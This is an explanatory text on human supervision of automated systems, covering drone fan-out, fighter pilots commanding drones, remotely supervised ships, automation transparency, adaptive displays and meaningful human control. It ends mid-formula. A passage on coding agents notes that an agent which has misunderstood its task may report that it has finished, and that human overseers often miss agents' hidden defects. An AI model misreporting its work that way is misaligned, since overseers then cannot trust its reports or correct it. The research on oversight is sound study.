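Someone supervising ten inspection drones has to find out which one needs help and may not be able to see any of them, whereas a driver taking back control has only one car to think about and can see the road ahead. This weakens the usual case for a head-up display, because the supervisor may have no outside view to overlay with symbols.

### Switching between machines

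Suppose one person is supervising five drones scanning the walls of tall buildings. Drone 3 loses its GPS signal and stops, just as drone 1 reports a low battery. The supervisor has to choose which to deal with, work out where that drone is and what it was doing, judge whether it is in danger, fix the problem and restart the automation. Then they have to find out what the other four drones did in the meantime.

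Each time supervisors switch machines, they have to recover the context, which is a small version of the out-of-the-loop problem. They can also attribute a fact to the wrong machine. For example, an air traffic controller watching two airports through cameras might remember that a runway is clear but mix up the airports. Mode errors also become more likely, since one drone may be following its programmed route while another waits for manual commands.

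### How many machines one person can supervise

Researchers use an estimate called fan-out:

fan-out = (time a machine can be left alone + time needed to attend to it) ÷ time needed to attend to it

*Human-Robot Interaction using VAHR* (2023) defines a robot's "neglect tolerance" as the time it can be left alone after an operator's command before its performance drops noticeably. If a drone can fly by itself for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, the fan-out, or number of drones one person can supervise, is (60 + 15) ÷ 15 = 5. The supervisor spends 15 seconds on each of the other four drones and returns to the first just as its 60 seconds run out.

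Better automation raises fan-out, the number of robots one operator can supervise at once. In a search-and-rescue task described in *Plan or not* (2014), fan-out was 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that could not. Fan-out is the inverse of the share of the operator's time that each robot takes up, so the robot that could plan took up about 43% of that time and the other about 60%.

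A better display can also raise the fan-out by shortening the time each machine needs. If the supervisor of the five drones could understand each one 5 seconds sooner, the fan-out would rise from 5 to (60 + 10) ÷ 10 = 7. But if the supervisor took an extra 5 seconds to recover the context at each switch, the fan-out would fall to (60 + 20) ÷ 20 = 4.

The formula also assumes that machines need attention at convenient times. With five drones, the supervisor in the example is busy every second. If one drone takes 45 seconds instead of 15, every drone after it has to wait an extra 30 seconds, because the supervisor has no spare time to catch up.

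If five drones each need help a fifth of the time, at random and independently instead of in turn, two or more will need help at once about 26% of the time. But problems often have a shared cause, such as GPS interference along one street, so several drones may fail together.

In one task in *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a robot handling a test tube needed 42 seconds of human intervention in 1,365 seconds of operation. At that rate, ten robots would take up 31% of one person's time, and the fan-out formula would allow more than 30. But the paper extrapolates from a single robot, and it warns that these averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times. It suggests pausing any robot that is waiting for help. That may work for a robot holding a test tube, but a drone with an almost empty battery cannot wait for long.

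According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), Olsen and Wood studied fan-out with simulated robots and found diminishing returns beyond about eight robots, though they thought the limit depended heavily on the task. The 2014 paper found no such plateau in some tasks with large swarms of simple robots, presumably because the operator directed the swarm as a whole and did not have to attend to each robot.

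### Fifteen drones in a headset

In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested a mixed-reality headset, which adds computer graphics to the wearer's view of the room. The pilot sees a three-dimensional model of the buildings with drones moving around it, all in miniature. The symbols line up with the model instead of the real buildings, so the pilot can see how close a drone is to a wall without being at the site. A flat map, a status board listing every drone, and the selected drone's camera view surround the model. Alerts appear in a corner of the pilot's view, with sounds for important events.

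Each drone can inspect by itself, follow a route the pilot has edited, or fly under manual control. When the pilot takes manual control, the drone's marker turns yellow on the model and the map, and the status board shows "Manual". The pilot can steer only one drone by hand. The others carry on, hold their position or fly home if they have a problem.

An early version automatically centred the model on the selected drone, turned the view and followed the drone. Pilots got to the drone faster but reported losing track of the wider mission. Xu and colleagues replaced this feature with a gentler zoom and a marker above the drone. Helping pilots get to one drone faster can apparently make it harder for them to return to the others.

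Six experienced pilots, five of them licensed, each supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones for seven minutes at a time. They had to deal with lost GPS signals and collision warnings while inspecting as much of five buildings as possible. The researchers froze each session three times and asked SAGAT questions, such as how many drones had stopped and why.

| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
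|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' status (out of 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of the mission's progress (out of 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Self-rated workload (out of 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

Xu and colleagues estimated a fan-out of 10.6, which they treat as an upper limit that assumes reliable automation. They conclude that pilots can supervise 5 to 10 drones while keeping their situation awareness. The upper end of that range looks optimistic, because nearly all the loss in awareness of the drones' status occurred as the number of drones rose from 5 to 10. One licensed pilot said five would be comfortable in the real world and ten would be "pushing it".

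Ten drones did nearly twice as much work as five, so a company that counted only inspected points would have no reason to think its pilots knew less about which drones were in trouble. The drop in productivity at 15 drones is hard to interpret because the fleet was already covering about 480 of the 532 available points, so some drones may have been running out of work.

Pilots' mission awareness appeared to improve with more drones in one respect, as their scores for identifying which buildings had drones working on them rose from 0.65 to 0.80. Xu and colleagues credit the display's live scan of the buildings. But guessing may also have raised the scores, because "all of them" is more likely to be a good answer with 15 drones and only five buildings.

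The pilots changed how they worked as the fleet grew. With five drones, they had time to improve routes and decide which building to finish first. With 15, they mostly left the automation alone and responded to alerts. One described repeatedly running through a mental checklist of the spread of the drones, the progress on each building, the warning sounds and the batteries. Relying on alerts saves attention, but a supervisor who does so will probably miss faults the system doesn't detect.

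The experiment had no comparison display, so it cannot show whether the headset worked better than an ordinary monitor. The averages are also rough because only six pilots took part. Each session lasted seven minutes, which is too short to reveal more than a little about wearing a headset for a whole shift.

Xu and colleagues say that earlier studies found three-dimensional interfaces better than flat ones for flying a single drone remotely, but few have looked at supervising several. For example, *SafeSpect* (2025), an augmented-reality display for drone inspections, focuses on controlling one drone by hand. Warden and colleagues found a speed advantage for overlaid displays, but it may not apply when supervisors cannot see the drones, because they have no real scene to combine with the display.

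### Watching for hazards on the ground and in the air

In a 2026 experiment, Wang and colleagues compared a vibrating vest with a set of screens, but did not test a headset. The screens were three 48-inch monitors showing four camera views from a simulated self-driving car or drone. After about ten seconds, a beep sounded and up to three other vehicles approached. Participants had no time limit for reporting how many there were, where they came from and in what order. They then rated their awareness and workload.

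| Average self-rating | Car | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness with screens only | 21.3 | 16.0 |
| Awareness with the vest only | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| Awareness with both | 25.5 | 21.5 |
| Workload with screens only | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Workload with the vest only | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| Workload with both | 4.8 | 5.8 |

People felt less aware and felt their workload was heavier when monitoring the drone than when monitoring the car. Hazards could approach the drone from 14 positions at three heights, compared with eight positions at one height for the car. The vest's signals were also more complicated for the drone, because vibrations on the back gave a hazard's direction while those on the chest or abdomen indicated that it was above or below. Since both differences were present together, their effects cannot be separated.

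The vest did not significantly change workload, so it is a promising way to direct a busy supervisor's attention without adding another symbol. But although participants reported the hazards aloud, Wang and colleagues analysed only the ratings, not whether participants identified the hazards correctly.

The participants also watched one vehicle at a time and never had to take control. The results therefore apply to spotting hazards around different kinds of vehicle, not to switching between several vehicles. Someone supervising a car and a drone at once would have to remember which one each vibration referred to.

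### Fighter pilots and drone wingmen

A fighter pilot directing drones must also fly their own aircraft. If flying takes half the pilot's attention, a fan-out of five falls to two and a half, or two drones in practice. Rules on autonomous weapons may also require a person to make some decisions, which would take more attention.

Several US tests have put the controls on a tablet. On 21 October 2025, an F-22 pilot over Nevada used one to command an MQ-20 jet drone, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). Lockheed Martin (2025), which builds the F-22, said the pilot directed the drone to carry out a specific mission profile.

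General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20* describes an F-22 commanding the company's MQ-20 drone to manoeuvre, change its waypoints, patrol an area and engage an airborne threat.

The US Navy announced in January 2026 that F-35 pilots had also controlled drones with touchscreen tablets during training (Sampson (2026), *As fighter pilots prepare to command drone wingmen*). A demonstration at Edwards Air Force Base in California used a tablet to command an MQ-20 from an F-35 over a data link that works beyond the line of sight (Singsit (2026), *Autonodyne’s Bashi tablet aids F-35 to MQ-20 remote command demo*).

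In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A, a drone that Anduril builds as a wingman for crewed fighters (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). The pilot issued "high-level tactical directives to a single YFQ-44A", according to the Air Force statement quoted by D'Urso (2026) in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*. The drone's software then carried out the manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks.

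The test showed that a pilot in flight can give a drone a task and that the drone can perform it. It used only one drone, so it could not show how well a pilot switches between several. A month later, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported that software from Shield AI had flown several such drones in formation. If drones can coordinate among themselves, a pilot might command them as a group. That would take less of the pilot's attention, but one mode error could affect the whole formation.

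Lockheed Martin describes its cockpit interface as "simple and intuitive". Researchers could check this claim by measuring how quickly pilots notice a drone doing the wrong task, and how well they fly their own aircraft meanwhile. No results on pilots' awareness from these tests appear to be public.

A tablet also makes the pilot look down. At the Farnborough Airshow in July 2026, BAE Systems presented an alternative called Project Intuity, a prototype helmet that projects information from several sources onto the visor. The company promises that the system will let pilots "command fleets of drones" by filtering the information and showing what matters most within their natural field of view. BAE showed a demonstrator, but Sampson reports that it did not say whether the helmet was tied to a particular programme or when it might enter service.

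A helmet display could also mark the direction of each wingman, subject to the usual errors from delay and alignment. Filtering is harder to get right. Hiding drones that are working normally would reduce clutter, but the software has to identify them correctly. A drone that is carrying out the wrong task without detecting an error might report normal status, and the filter would then hide it when the pilot most needs to see it.

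### Ships with their crews ashore

A supervisor on shore does not fly an aircraft or look out through a window. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) reviews 100 studies of autonomous ships and distinguishes remote control, in which the operator steers the ship in real time, from remote supervision, in which the ship navigates by itself and the operator intervenes only when necessary.

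A remote supervisor can work as a backup or standby operator. A backup operator follows the navigation information and decides whether to take over, much like a pilot watching an autopilot. A standby operator waits for the system to signal that it needs help, like the driver of a Level 3 car. Zhang and colleagues found that unsafe human actions were concentrated in handovers and emergencies, when the operator has to resume active involvement quickly.

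Operators usually get more warning on ships than in cars. If two ships are 6 nautical miles apart and heading straight for each other at 15 knots each, they will meet in 12 minutes. But a large ship turns and stops slowly, so the operator has to act well before then, and also has to find out what the ship is doing, where the other traffic is and which collision rule applies.

The alert therefore has to show the operator the problem as well as make a noise. Zhang and colleagues recommend showing collision risk on the chart, including how close another ship will come and how soon. A standby operator could then see the most urgent problem without working it out from separate readings. If one operator covers several ships, the alert also has to show which ship it concerns. A storm or a failed communications link could still produce several requests at once.

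A fixed screen seems better suited to this job than a headset. The operator can glance at it as soon as the alarm sounds, without putting anything on, and a colleague can look at the same picture and point out a mistake. A headset would be tiring to wear through hours of quiet monitoring, and the operator has no outside view to keep in sight while reading the display. This argument rests on the nature of the job, not on a direct comparison of the two displays.

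Headsets may be more useful once the operator starts steering. Zhang and colleagues describe immersive displays that let operators look around a ship and find nearby objects, which could help in a crowded harbour. The operator could keep the chart on a fixed screen during the watch and put on a headset only for close manoeuvring, if the handover left enough time.

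## How much the display should explain

Whether the display is a wall screen, a tablet or a visor, its designer has to decide how much of the automation's working to show. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. Boeing had added MCAS to make the new model handle like older 737s, and in both crashes it activated because a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The cockpit displays did not show when MCAS was active and the flight manual did not mention it, so at least the first crew had probably never heard of it.

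*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) uses the Boeing 737 MAX crashes to separate two opposite meanings of "transparency". In remote control, for example, engineers call a system transparent if its users can forget it is there, which is roughly how Boeing treated MCAS. In research on supervisory control, a transparent interface shows what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. This section uses the second meaning. Hiding automation is not always a mistake, though. Electronic stability control silently corrects skids in cars, and a driver would gain little from an explanation of each correction. Skraaning and colleagues also expect that showing operators everything about advanced automation would overload them.

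### Action, reason, prediction

The best-known scheme for deciding what to show is the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues developed for military personnel working with robots and planning software. Its three levels follow Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. Level 1 shows the automation's current action and goal, Level 2 adds its reasons, and Level 3 adds its predictions and their uncertainty.

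Suppose an airliner is descending on autopilot along its programmed path and must cross a waypoint at or below 24,000 feet. A strong tailwind carries it forward faster than planned. Descending steeply enough to stay on the path would make it fly too fast, so the autopilot leaves the path and holds 280 knots. Four minutes from the waypoint, the aircraft is passing 32,000 feet and descending at 1,800 feet a minute, so it will cross at 32,000 − (4 × 1,800) = 24,800 feet. If the descent rate could vary by 250 feet a minute either way, the aircraft could cross anywhere from 23,800 to 25,800 feet.

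| Level | Text the display adds | Characters so far | Reading time so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Holding 280 knots, not the path | 31 | 1.5 seconds |
| 2 | Too fast to follow the path | 58 | 3 seconds |
| 3 | Will cross 800 feet too high, give or take 1,000 | 106 | 5.5 seconds |

These reading times assume an ordinary speed of about four words a second. A mode label such as VNAV SPD has only eight characters, and a trained pilot can read it at a glance, but it conveys only part of Level 1. A pilot with four minutes to spare has time for a message that takes 5.5 seconds to read, but a driver with 5 seconds to avoid a collision could not finish reading it before impact.

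A picture can replace much of the text. On a side view like Vakil's, the predicted path would run above the waypoint, and a shaded band around the path could show the uncertainty. The pilot would probably understand this faster than ten words of text, but the picture needs a lot more screen space.

In this example, the prediction is probably more useful than the reason. From the prediction and its uncertainty, the pilot can see that the aircraft may miss the restriction but may still meet it, so waiting a minute before extending the speed brakes could be sensible. The pilot can use the reason to check the automation. For example, "too fast" may be wrong if the other pilot's airspeed indicator shows a much lower speed.

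In *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency And Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018) reviewed research on the model and concluded that it remains an effective tool for shared understanding and well-judged trust. Skraaning and colleagues looked at much of the same research and thought it was too early to accept the model. Designers had put the same kind of information at different levels, the few improvements in situation awareness were small, and the experiments needed a baseline condition for comparison.

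### What the experiments found

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, looked beyond Chen's model and found 17 experimental studies that compared more and less transparent automation in safety-critical work. Eight of them used the model. The benefits depended on what people had to do.

| What people did | Studies | Effect of more transparency |
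|---|---|---|
| Judged the automation's proposals | 6 | Usually better at accepting good proposals and rejecting bad ones, with no change in workload |
| Supervised the automation and stepped in when needed | 5 | Mostly better performance and lower workload, with some exceptions |
| Only watched | 6 | Unclear, because few studies measured performance |

Only two of the 17 studies found that transparency increased workload. In one, people looked at the display for longer at a time. In the other, they rated the task as more *physically* demanding, perhaps because they had more text to read. There is therefore little support for the common fear that explanations will overload the operator, at least at the amounts of explanation tested, though nobody in these studies had to watch a machine for a whole shift.

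The review has some familiar weaknesses. Twelve of the studies used non-experts, typically students or members of the public, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. Only nine studies measured situation awareness. One of those found an improvement with SAGAT, which pauses the task to ask participants questions, but none with SART, which relies on self-ratings.

All 17 studies also added information cumulatively. People who saw the automation's predictions generally saw its reasons too, so the results cannot show whether predictions alone would work as well. This matters for head-up displays, where a designer may have room for only one line.

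In a later experiment, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 professional ship's navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings (*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*). Transparency affected the navigators' situation awareness and performance but not their workload, according to van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*.

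### Knowing more and catching errors

Nuclear control room experiments show why measuring people's awareness is a poor substitute for counting the problems they catch. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three studies with licensed crews in a full-plant simulator.

The first two studies concerned small pieces of automation, such as the controllers for individual components. The more transparent displays showed the automation's activity next to the component it was controlling, and the system also announced some of its actions aloud. Operators responded faster to faults, detected more deviations in the plant and reported less workload. Their self-rated awareness did not change in the first study but improved in the second, when the announcements included both what had failed and why.

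In the third study, a single automated system ran the procedures for starting up the whole plant. Separate displays showed the step it was on, its past and current activities, and any alerts. Crews with these displays were no more aware of what was happening than crews without them, and were worse at detecting deviations and checking information.

van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators could not watch both the plant and the automation, and that the separate displays drew their attention away. This resembles attentional tunnelling, with a description of the automation in place of the flight symbols. But the third study changed both the kind of automation and the place where the information appeared, so it cannot show which caused the trouble. A designer might get better results by putting the explanation beside the thing it explains, for instance by putting "not the path" next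 to the path deviation scale.

Even these results mostly concern noticing faults in the plant. The studies in which people judged proposals come closer to testing whether people can catch the automation's own errors, since some proposals were wrong. But those people knew that each proposal needed a decision. A pilot watching an autopilot gets no such prompt, and may have gone months without seeing it make an error.

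### More automation, harder failures

The difference between judging a proposal and watching an action resembles a difference in what automation researchers call the *degree of automation*. This degree rises as a computer moves from gathering information to interpreting it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. It also rises if the computer gets more authority at any of these stages.

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues pooled 18 experiments that compared degrees of automation. They found that more automation helped when it worked and made things worse when it failed. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

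The results are rank correlations, on a scale from −1 (performance always got worse as automation increased) to +1 (it always got better). The average was +0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after the automation broke down and people had to take over. The average for situation awareness was −0.29, although four of the 11 experiments that measured awareness found no effect and two found an improvement.

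The trade-off was much steeper in six experiments that compared automation that only interpreted the situation with automation that also chose what to do. The correlations were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The second correlation is uncertain because only nine of the 18 experiments tested a breakdown, and only some of those nine are among these six. Still, it fits Endsley and Kiris's view that passivity causes the out-of-the-loop problem.

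A display can show the reason for the computer's choice, but reading a reason takes much less work than finding one, so better explanations may not remove the trade-off. The 2014 analysis found no sign that clearer displays had reduced it, though the team thought the data too thin to rule out a benefit. The evidence for transparency is strongest where people still had to accept or reject a proposal.

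Some researchers doubt that the trade-off exists outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for it in a full nuclear simulator, where expert operators used a computerised procedure system with varying amounts of automation. They concluded that their results did not support the lumberjack effect.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues reply in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the procedure system never failed. The failure was in a plant valve, and automation that is still working might well help an operator deal with that. The awareness test also asked which measurements were important, not what their values were. Wickens and colleagues are defending their own theory, but their objection about the valve seems decisive. They acknowledge that how far the effect extends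 to real workplaces is an open question, and that most of their original data came from laboratory tasks.

### When a clear explanation is wrong

The airliner in the earlier example could also leave its path with no tailwind if a faulty sensor read the airspeed too high. The autopilot would then raise the nose to slow an aircraft that was already slow. The display would add "Too fast to follow the path", which would match the airspeed readout because both use the same sensor. The pilot might otherwise have wondered why the aircraft was leaving its path, but may stop looking for the cause because the message appears to explain it.

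Some pilots in Johnson and Pritchett's simulator invented their own explanation for the steep descent. A display that supplied an explanation would have made the descent even easier to accept.

There is some evidence that explanations can make people more confident in wrong judgments. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. People missed errors when they reviewed the usual list and summary of an agent's steps, because long lists overwhelmed them and summaries could hide the faulty step. The researchers then built a display meant to make errors easier to find, and it raised people's confidence, especially when they were wrong.

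In one experiment that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, airline pilots checked recommended diversions less when the planning system was more transparent. They may have checked less because the explanation had already answered their questions, or because they trusted the system too much. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to include some wrong recommendations with good explanations and count how many people accept them.

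A designer can reduce the risk by showing evidence from a source that the automation does not use. In the example, the other pilot's airspeed reading would be more useful than a better-worded reason. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest studying "cognitive forcing functions", which make people think before they accept an answer. For example, a planning tool could ask for the operator's own estimate before showing its prediction. That would suit a diversion, when the operator has minutes to spare, better than a landing.

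### Displays that choose what to show

The display could vary how much it explains with the situation, since a full explanation may take too long to read and a short one may leave too much out. It might show only the automation's mode during a busy approach, and add reasons and predictions during cruise. Some adaptive displays adapt to the task, while others adapt to how busy the operator is, which they estimate from eye movements, brain activity or other signals.

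*Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* describes performance as an upside-down U, best at moderate workload and worse when people are bored or overwhelmed. An adaptive display might therefore give supervisors more to think about when they are bored and less when they are busy. For remotely supervised ships, Zhang and colleagues propose using estimates of the operator's state to adjust what the system explains and when.

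Estimating whether someone understands is much harder than estimating whether they are busy. Smith and colleagues could not predict comprehension from bodily signals at all, so there is currently very little basis for designing a display that withholds an explanation when the operator seems to understand.

An adaptive display can also hide something important. If Asiana flight 214 had carried one, it might have hidden the autothrottle's change to HOLD as a minor detail during a busy approach, when it was the most important fact in the cockpit. When no message appears, the supervisor cannot tell whether nothing has happened or the display has filtered it out. The display in effect has modes of its own, which the supervisor must also track.

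Janaka, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *You Cannot Optimize What You Cannot Measure*, argue that designers cannot check an adaptive display by testing it in a few situations, as they can with a fixed one, because it may show, suppress or delay information in more situations than anyone can list beforehand. Most experiments on see-through head-mounted displays still use fixed conditions and a single session, which is too short to show how trust changes after the display makes a mistake.

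A gain on one task can hide a loss on another. For example, a messaging system for smart glasses made people 40% faster at messaging, but their accuracy at a physical activity fell from 99.1% to 96.6%. Their error rate therefore nearly quadrupled, from 0.9% to 3.4%. For a supervisor, the equivalent would be a display that speeds up responses to one drone while problems develop with the others.

Janaka and colleagues propose measuring both tasks together as conditions change, for instance when a crowd thickens or the head tracker fails. Where trust matters, they want at least three sessions with deliberate errors. Until someone has tested a filter this way, it seems safest to always show the mode, the target and whether the automation is engaged, and to filter only reasons and predictions. A small mark could show that the filter has hidden something.

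### Head-up displays for AI software

Some software designers want to use head-up displays for work that doesn't involve a vehicle. Litt (2025), in *Enough AI copilots! We need AI HUDs*, discusses a 1992 talk by the computer scientist Mark Weiser, who disliked the idea of a computer as a "copilot" that a person talks to. Weiser wanted a cockpit that made pilots naturally aware of nearby aircraft, so that they wouldn't need an assistant to shout a warning.

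Litt's everyday example is a spellchecker, which puts a red line under a word without discussing the user's spelling. For programmers, he suggests using AI to build a visual display of how a program runs, instead of asking an AI assistant to fix a bug. The programmer can then find the bug and may notice other problems too. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called this an interesting way to frame the design of tools that go beyond chat.

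Litt offers the idea as an opinion, with no experiment behind it, and does not think such displays are always better. He suggests delegating routine work to an assistant and giving experts good instruments for extraordinary cases, such as an airliner hitting a flock of birds. But Bainbridge's objection applies here, because an expert who has delegated the routine work may not know enough about the situation when an emergency occurs. Aviation also gives little support to the hope that people become aware of whatever is in front of them. And a page with no spellchecker marks can be falsely reassuring, since a spellchecker shows nothing when someone types "form" for "from".

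The closest thing to a test is an experiment by Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe-GUIDE*. They built a live map of a software project and put it beside the chat window of a coding agent, an AI program that writes and edits code. Boxes represent what the parts of the software do, and arrows show how they work together. A box blinks while the agent works on that part and stays highlighted after a change. Sixteen developers each extended an existing program in three 15-minute tasks, half of them with the map and half with chat alone.

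| Median result | Map and chat | Chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the features they had built (out of 16) | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Time for the first task | 10.1 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
| Time for the second task | 10.3 minutes | 14.5 minutes |
| Time for the third task | 9.6 minutes | 11.9 minutes |
| Trust in the agent (out of 20) | 17 | 18 |

The map made hardly any difference to overall understanding, which was poor in both groups. Developers with the map seemed to know more about how the parts fitted together but less about where the code was. They also kept up their pace as the project grew, while the others slowed down. This was one of the clearer differences, though the experiment was very small. An AI model marked the answers, with no independent human marker.

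Developers with the map still sent 43 of their 47 requests through chat and used the map mainly to look around and follow changes. All eight admitted accepting some changes without really checking them. Every developer's program passed the supplied tests. The slightly lower trust could mean that the map made people more careful, but there is no way to tell because Chou and colleagues did not plant errors to see who would catch them.

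Other work suggests that catching errors is the hard part. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents at work. They ran tests and inspected the results, but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, though their success at finding defects varied widely. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers said they relied on spot checks and rules of thumb for oversight and did no full review.

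Designers are already making displays for supervising several agents at once. *Project Progress Desk* (2026) presents a display that shows at a glance where all of a developer's projects stand with Claude Code and Codex, two widely used coding agents. A developer with ten projects faces much the same problem as a pilot with ten drones. A status board helps with agents that report being stuck, but an agent that has misunderstood its task may report that it has finished.

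## Meaningful human control and what a display can contribute

Meaningful human control is the principle that people must have real influence over, and responsibility for, what an automated system does. A developer who accepts a coding agent's changes without checking them has the final say over the software but little real influence on it. A pilot who has misread the automation's mode is in much the same position.

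### Control over what?

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the British campaign group Article 36, argued that international law should require such control over individual attacks. The British government already held that people would always control its weapons, so the dispute was about what made control meaningful. In a briefing for members of parliament, Article 36 (2015) wrote that control had to be more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer".

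Others adopted the phrase but often left out "individual attacks". *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warned that without those words the phrase might mean control over the whole weapon, its critical functions or each attack. The same ambiguity arises in a cockpit. The captain at Strasbourg could have disconnected the autopilot at any moment, so he controlled whether it flew the aircraft, but he had no useful control over the descent because he thought he had selected a different one.

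### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, 2018) is the best-known attempt to define the principle. It adapts John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action if it comes from a process that is their own and that responds to reasons. For example, a driver who would brake for a child is responsible for driving on when the road is clear, but a driver having a seizure is not, because they would drive on even if a child were in the road.

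They propose two conditions for an automated system. One, the tracking condition, is that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. At Strasbourg, the captain's reason for descending was to reach the runway safely. The autopilot did not track that reason, because it responded to the number in the window and would have flown the same descent whether or not a mountain was in the way.

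The tracing condition requires that the outcome can be traced to at least one person who helped design or operate the system. That person must understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does. The Asiana captain knew that he was responsible for the landing but misunderstood the autothrottle. A Boeing engineer might have understood the autothrottle but not expected to be held responsible for that landing. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when nobody has both kinds of understanding.

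Neither condition requires anyone to be watching. Some F-16s have a system that pulls the aircraft up if it is about to hit the ground, and the system has saved a pilot who had passed out. It tracks the pilot's reasons very well even when the pilot cannot supervise anything. Meaningful human control therefore does not always require a display, and even an excellent display may not provide it.

The account is hard to apply because people's reasons conflict. An airline may want a descent that saves fuel, while the captain wants a wider safety margin, and the tracking condition does not settle whose reasons the autopilot should follow. There is also no agreed scale for how well a system tracks anyone's reasons.

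*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) tries to turn the philosophy into four properties that engineers can use. For a self-driving car, they are roughly as follows. The maker specifies where and when the car may drive itself, including moral as well as technical limits, and the car stays within those limits. The driver and the car have compatible representations of the road and of each other's abilities. The driver's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the car. Each of the car's actions is linked to a person who knows they are responsible for it.

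A display is most useful for keeping the operator's understanding of the situation compatible with the system's. For example, when rain drops a car from Level 3 to Level 2 automation, the display can tell a driver who still thinks it is safe to read that they must now supervise the car. Manufacturers, employers and courts have the job of matching people's responsibility to their ability to control the system.

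### A chain of requirements

For a supervisor facing a failure, these ideas come down to six practical requirements. All six have to hold.

| The supervisor must | What a head-up display can supply | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| See the automation's state | The mode, the target and whether the automation is engaged, in the forward view | The pilot may not notice a change, or the display may be wrong |
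| Understand it | A predicted path, or a label that describes what the aircraft will do | The pilot may not know what the mode means for the rest of the flight |
| Have time to act | An earlier warning, if the display can predict the problem | The failure may be too sudden to predict |
| Have the authority to act | A reminder of who is in charge | The system or the employer may not allow a veto |
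| Have a working way to intervene | Confirmation that a command has taken effect | The control may be too weak, too slow or broken |
| Be fairly answerable for the result | A record of what the supervisor was shown | Training, fatigue and design may have made success unlikely |

Seeing is the requirement that a head-up display meets most directly, and the Boeing 747 experiment allows a rough estimate of the benefit. Seven of the 20 pilots apparently never looked at the mode label, and four pilots corrected the mode in time. Assuming those four were among the 13 who looked, 31% of the pilots who looked succeeded. If a head-up display had made all 20 look and the success rate had stayed the same, about six would have corrected the mode in time instead of four. This is only an illustration, because the seven who never looked may have differed from the others in other ways, but it shows how much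 an unmet requirement can limit the benefit of meeting another.

Better understanding could have helped more of them, and a display can also improve understanding by showing the predicted path. But it cannot replace the training a pilot needs to judge whether the path is right. It also does little to reduce the passivity behind the out-of-the-loop problem.

An operator's authority depends on how the designer and the employer divide the work between operator and system. At the fully automatic level in Endsley and Kiris's navigation experiment, participants had no say in the program's decisions. A better display would have helped them see a bad decision more clearly, but would not have let them change it.

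The second Boeing 737 MAX crash, in Ethiopia in 2019, shows why a means of intervention has to work in the conditions where people need it. The crew correctly switched off the electric motor that MCAS was using to push the nose down. They then had to correct the trim by turning a wheel by hand, but the aircraft was flying so fast that the forces on its tail made the wheel too hard to turn. They apparently switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. A display that named MCAS might have helped them act sooner, at a lower speed, but it could not have made the wheel easier to turn at high speed.

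### A perfect display and too little time

Some armoured vehicles carry a system that detects an incoming rocket and fires a projectile to destroy it. A rocket fired from 200 metres away and travelling at an average of 250 metres a second will arrive in 0.8 seconds, and the system has to fire within about 0.4 seconds to stop it.

The vehicle's commander is wearing a flawless helmet display. It shows the rocket, the point where the system will intercept it, and a bystander who is close enough for the explosion to kill. The commander also has a button that will stop the system from firing. The time to spare is

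time to spare = time until the system fires − (time to notice + time to understand + time to decide and press + time for the system to stop)

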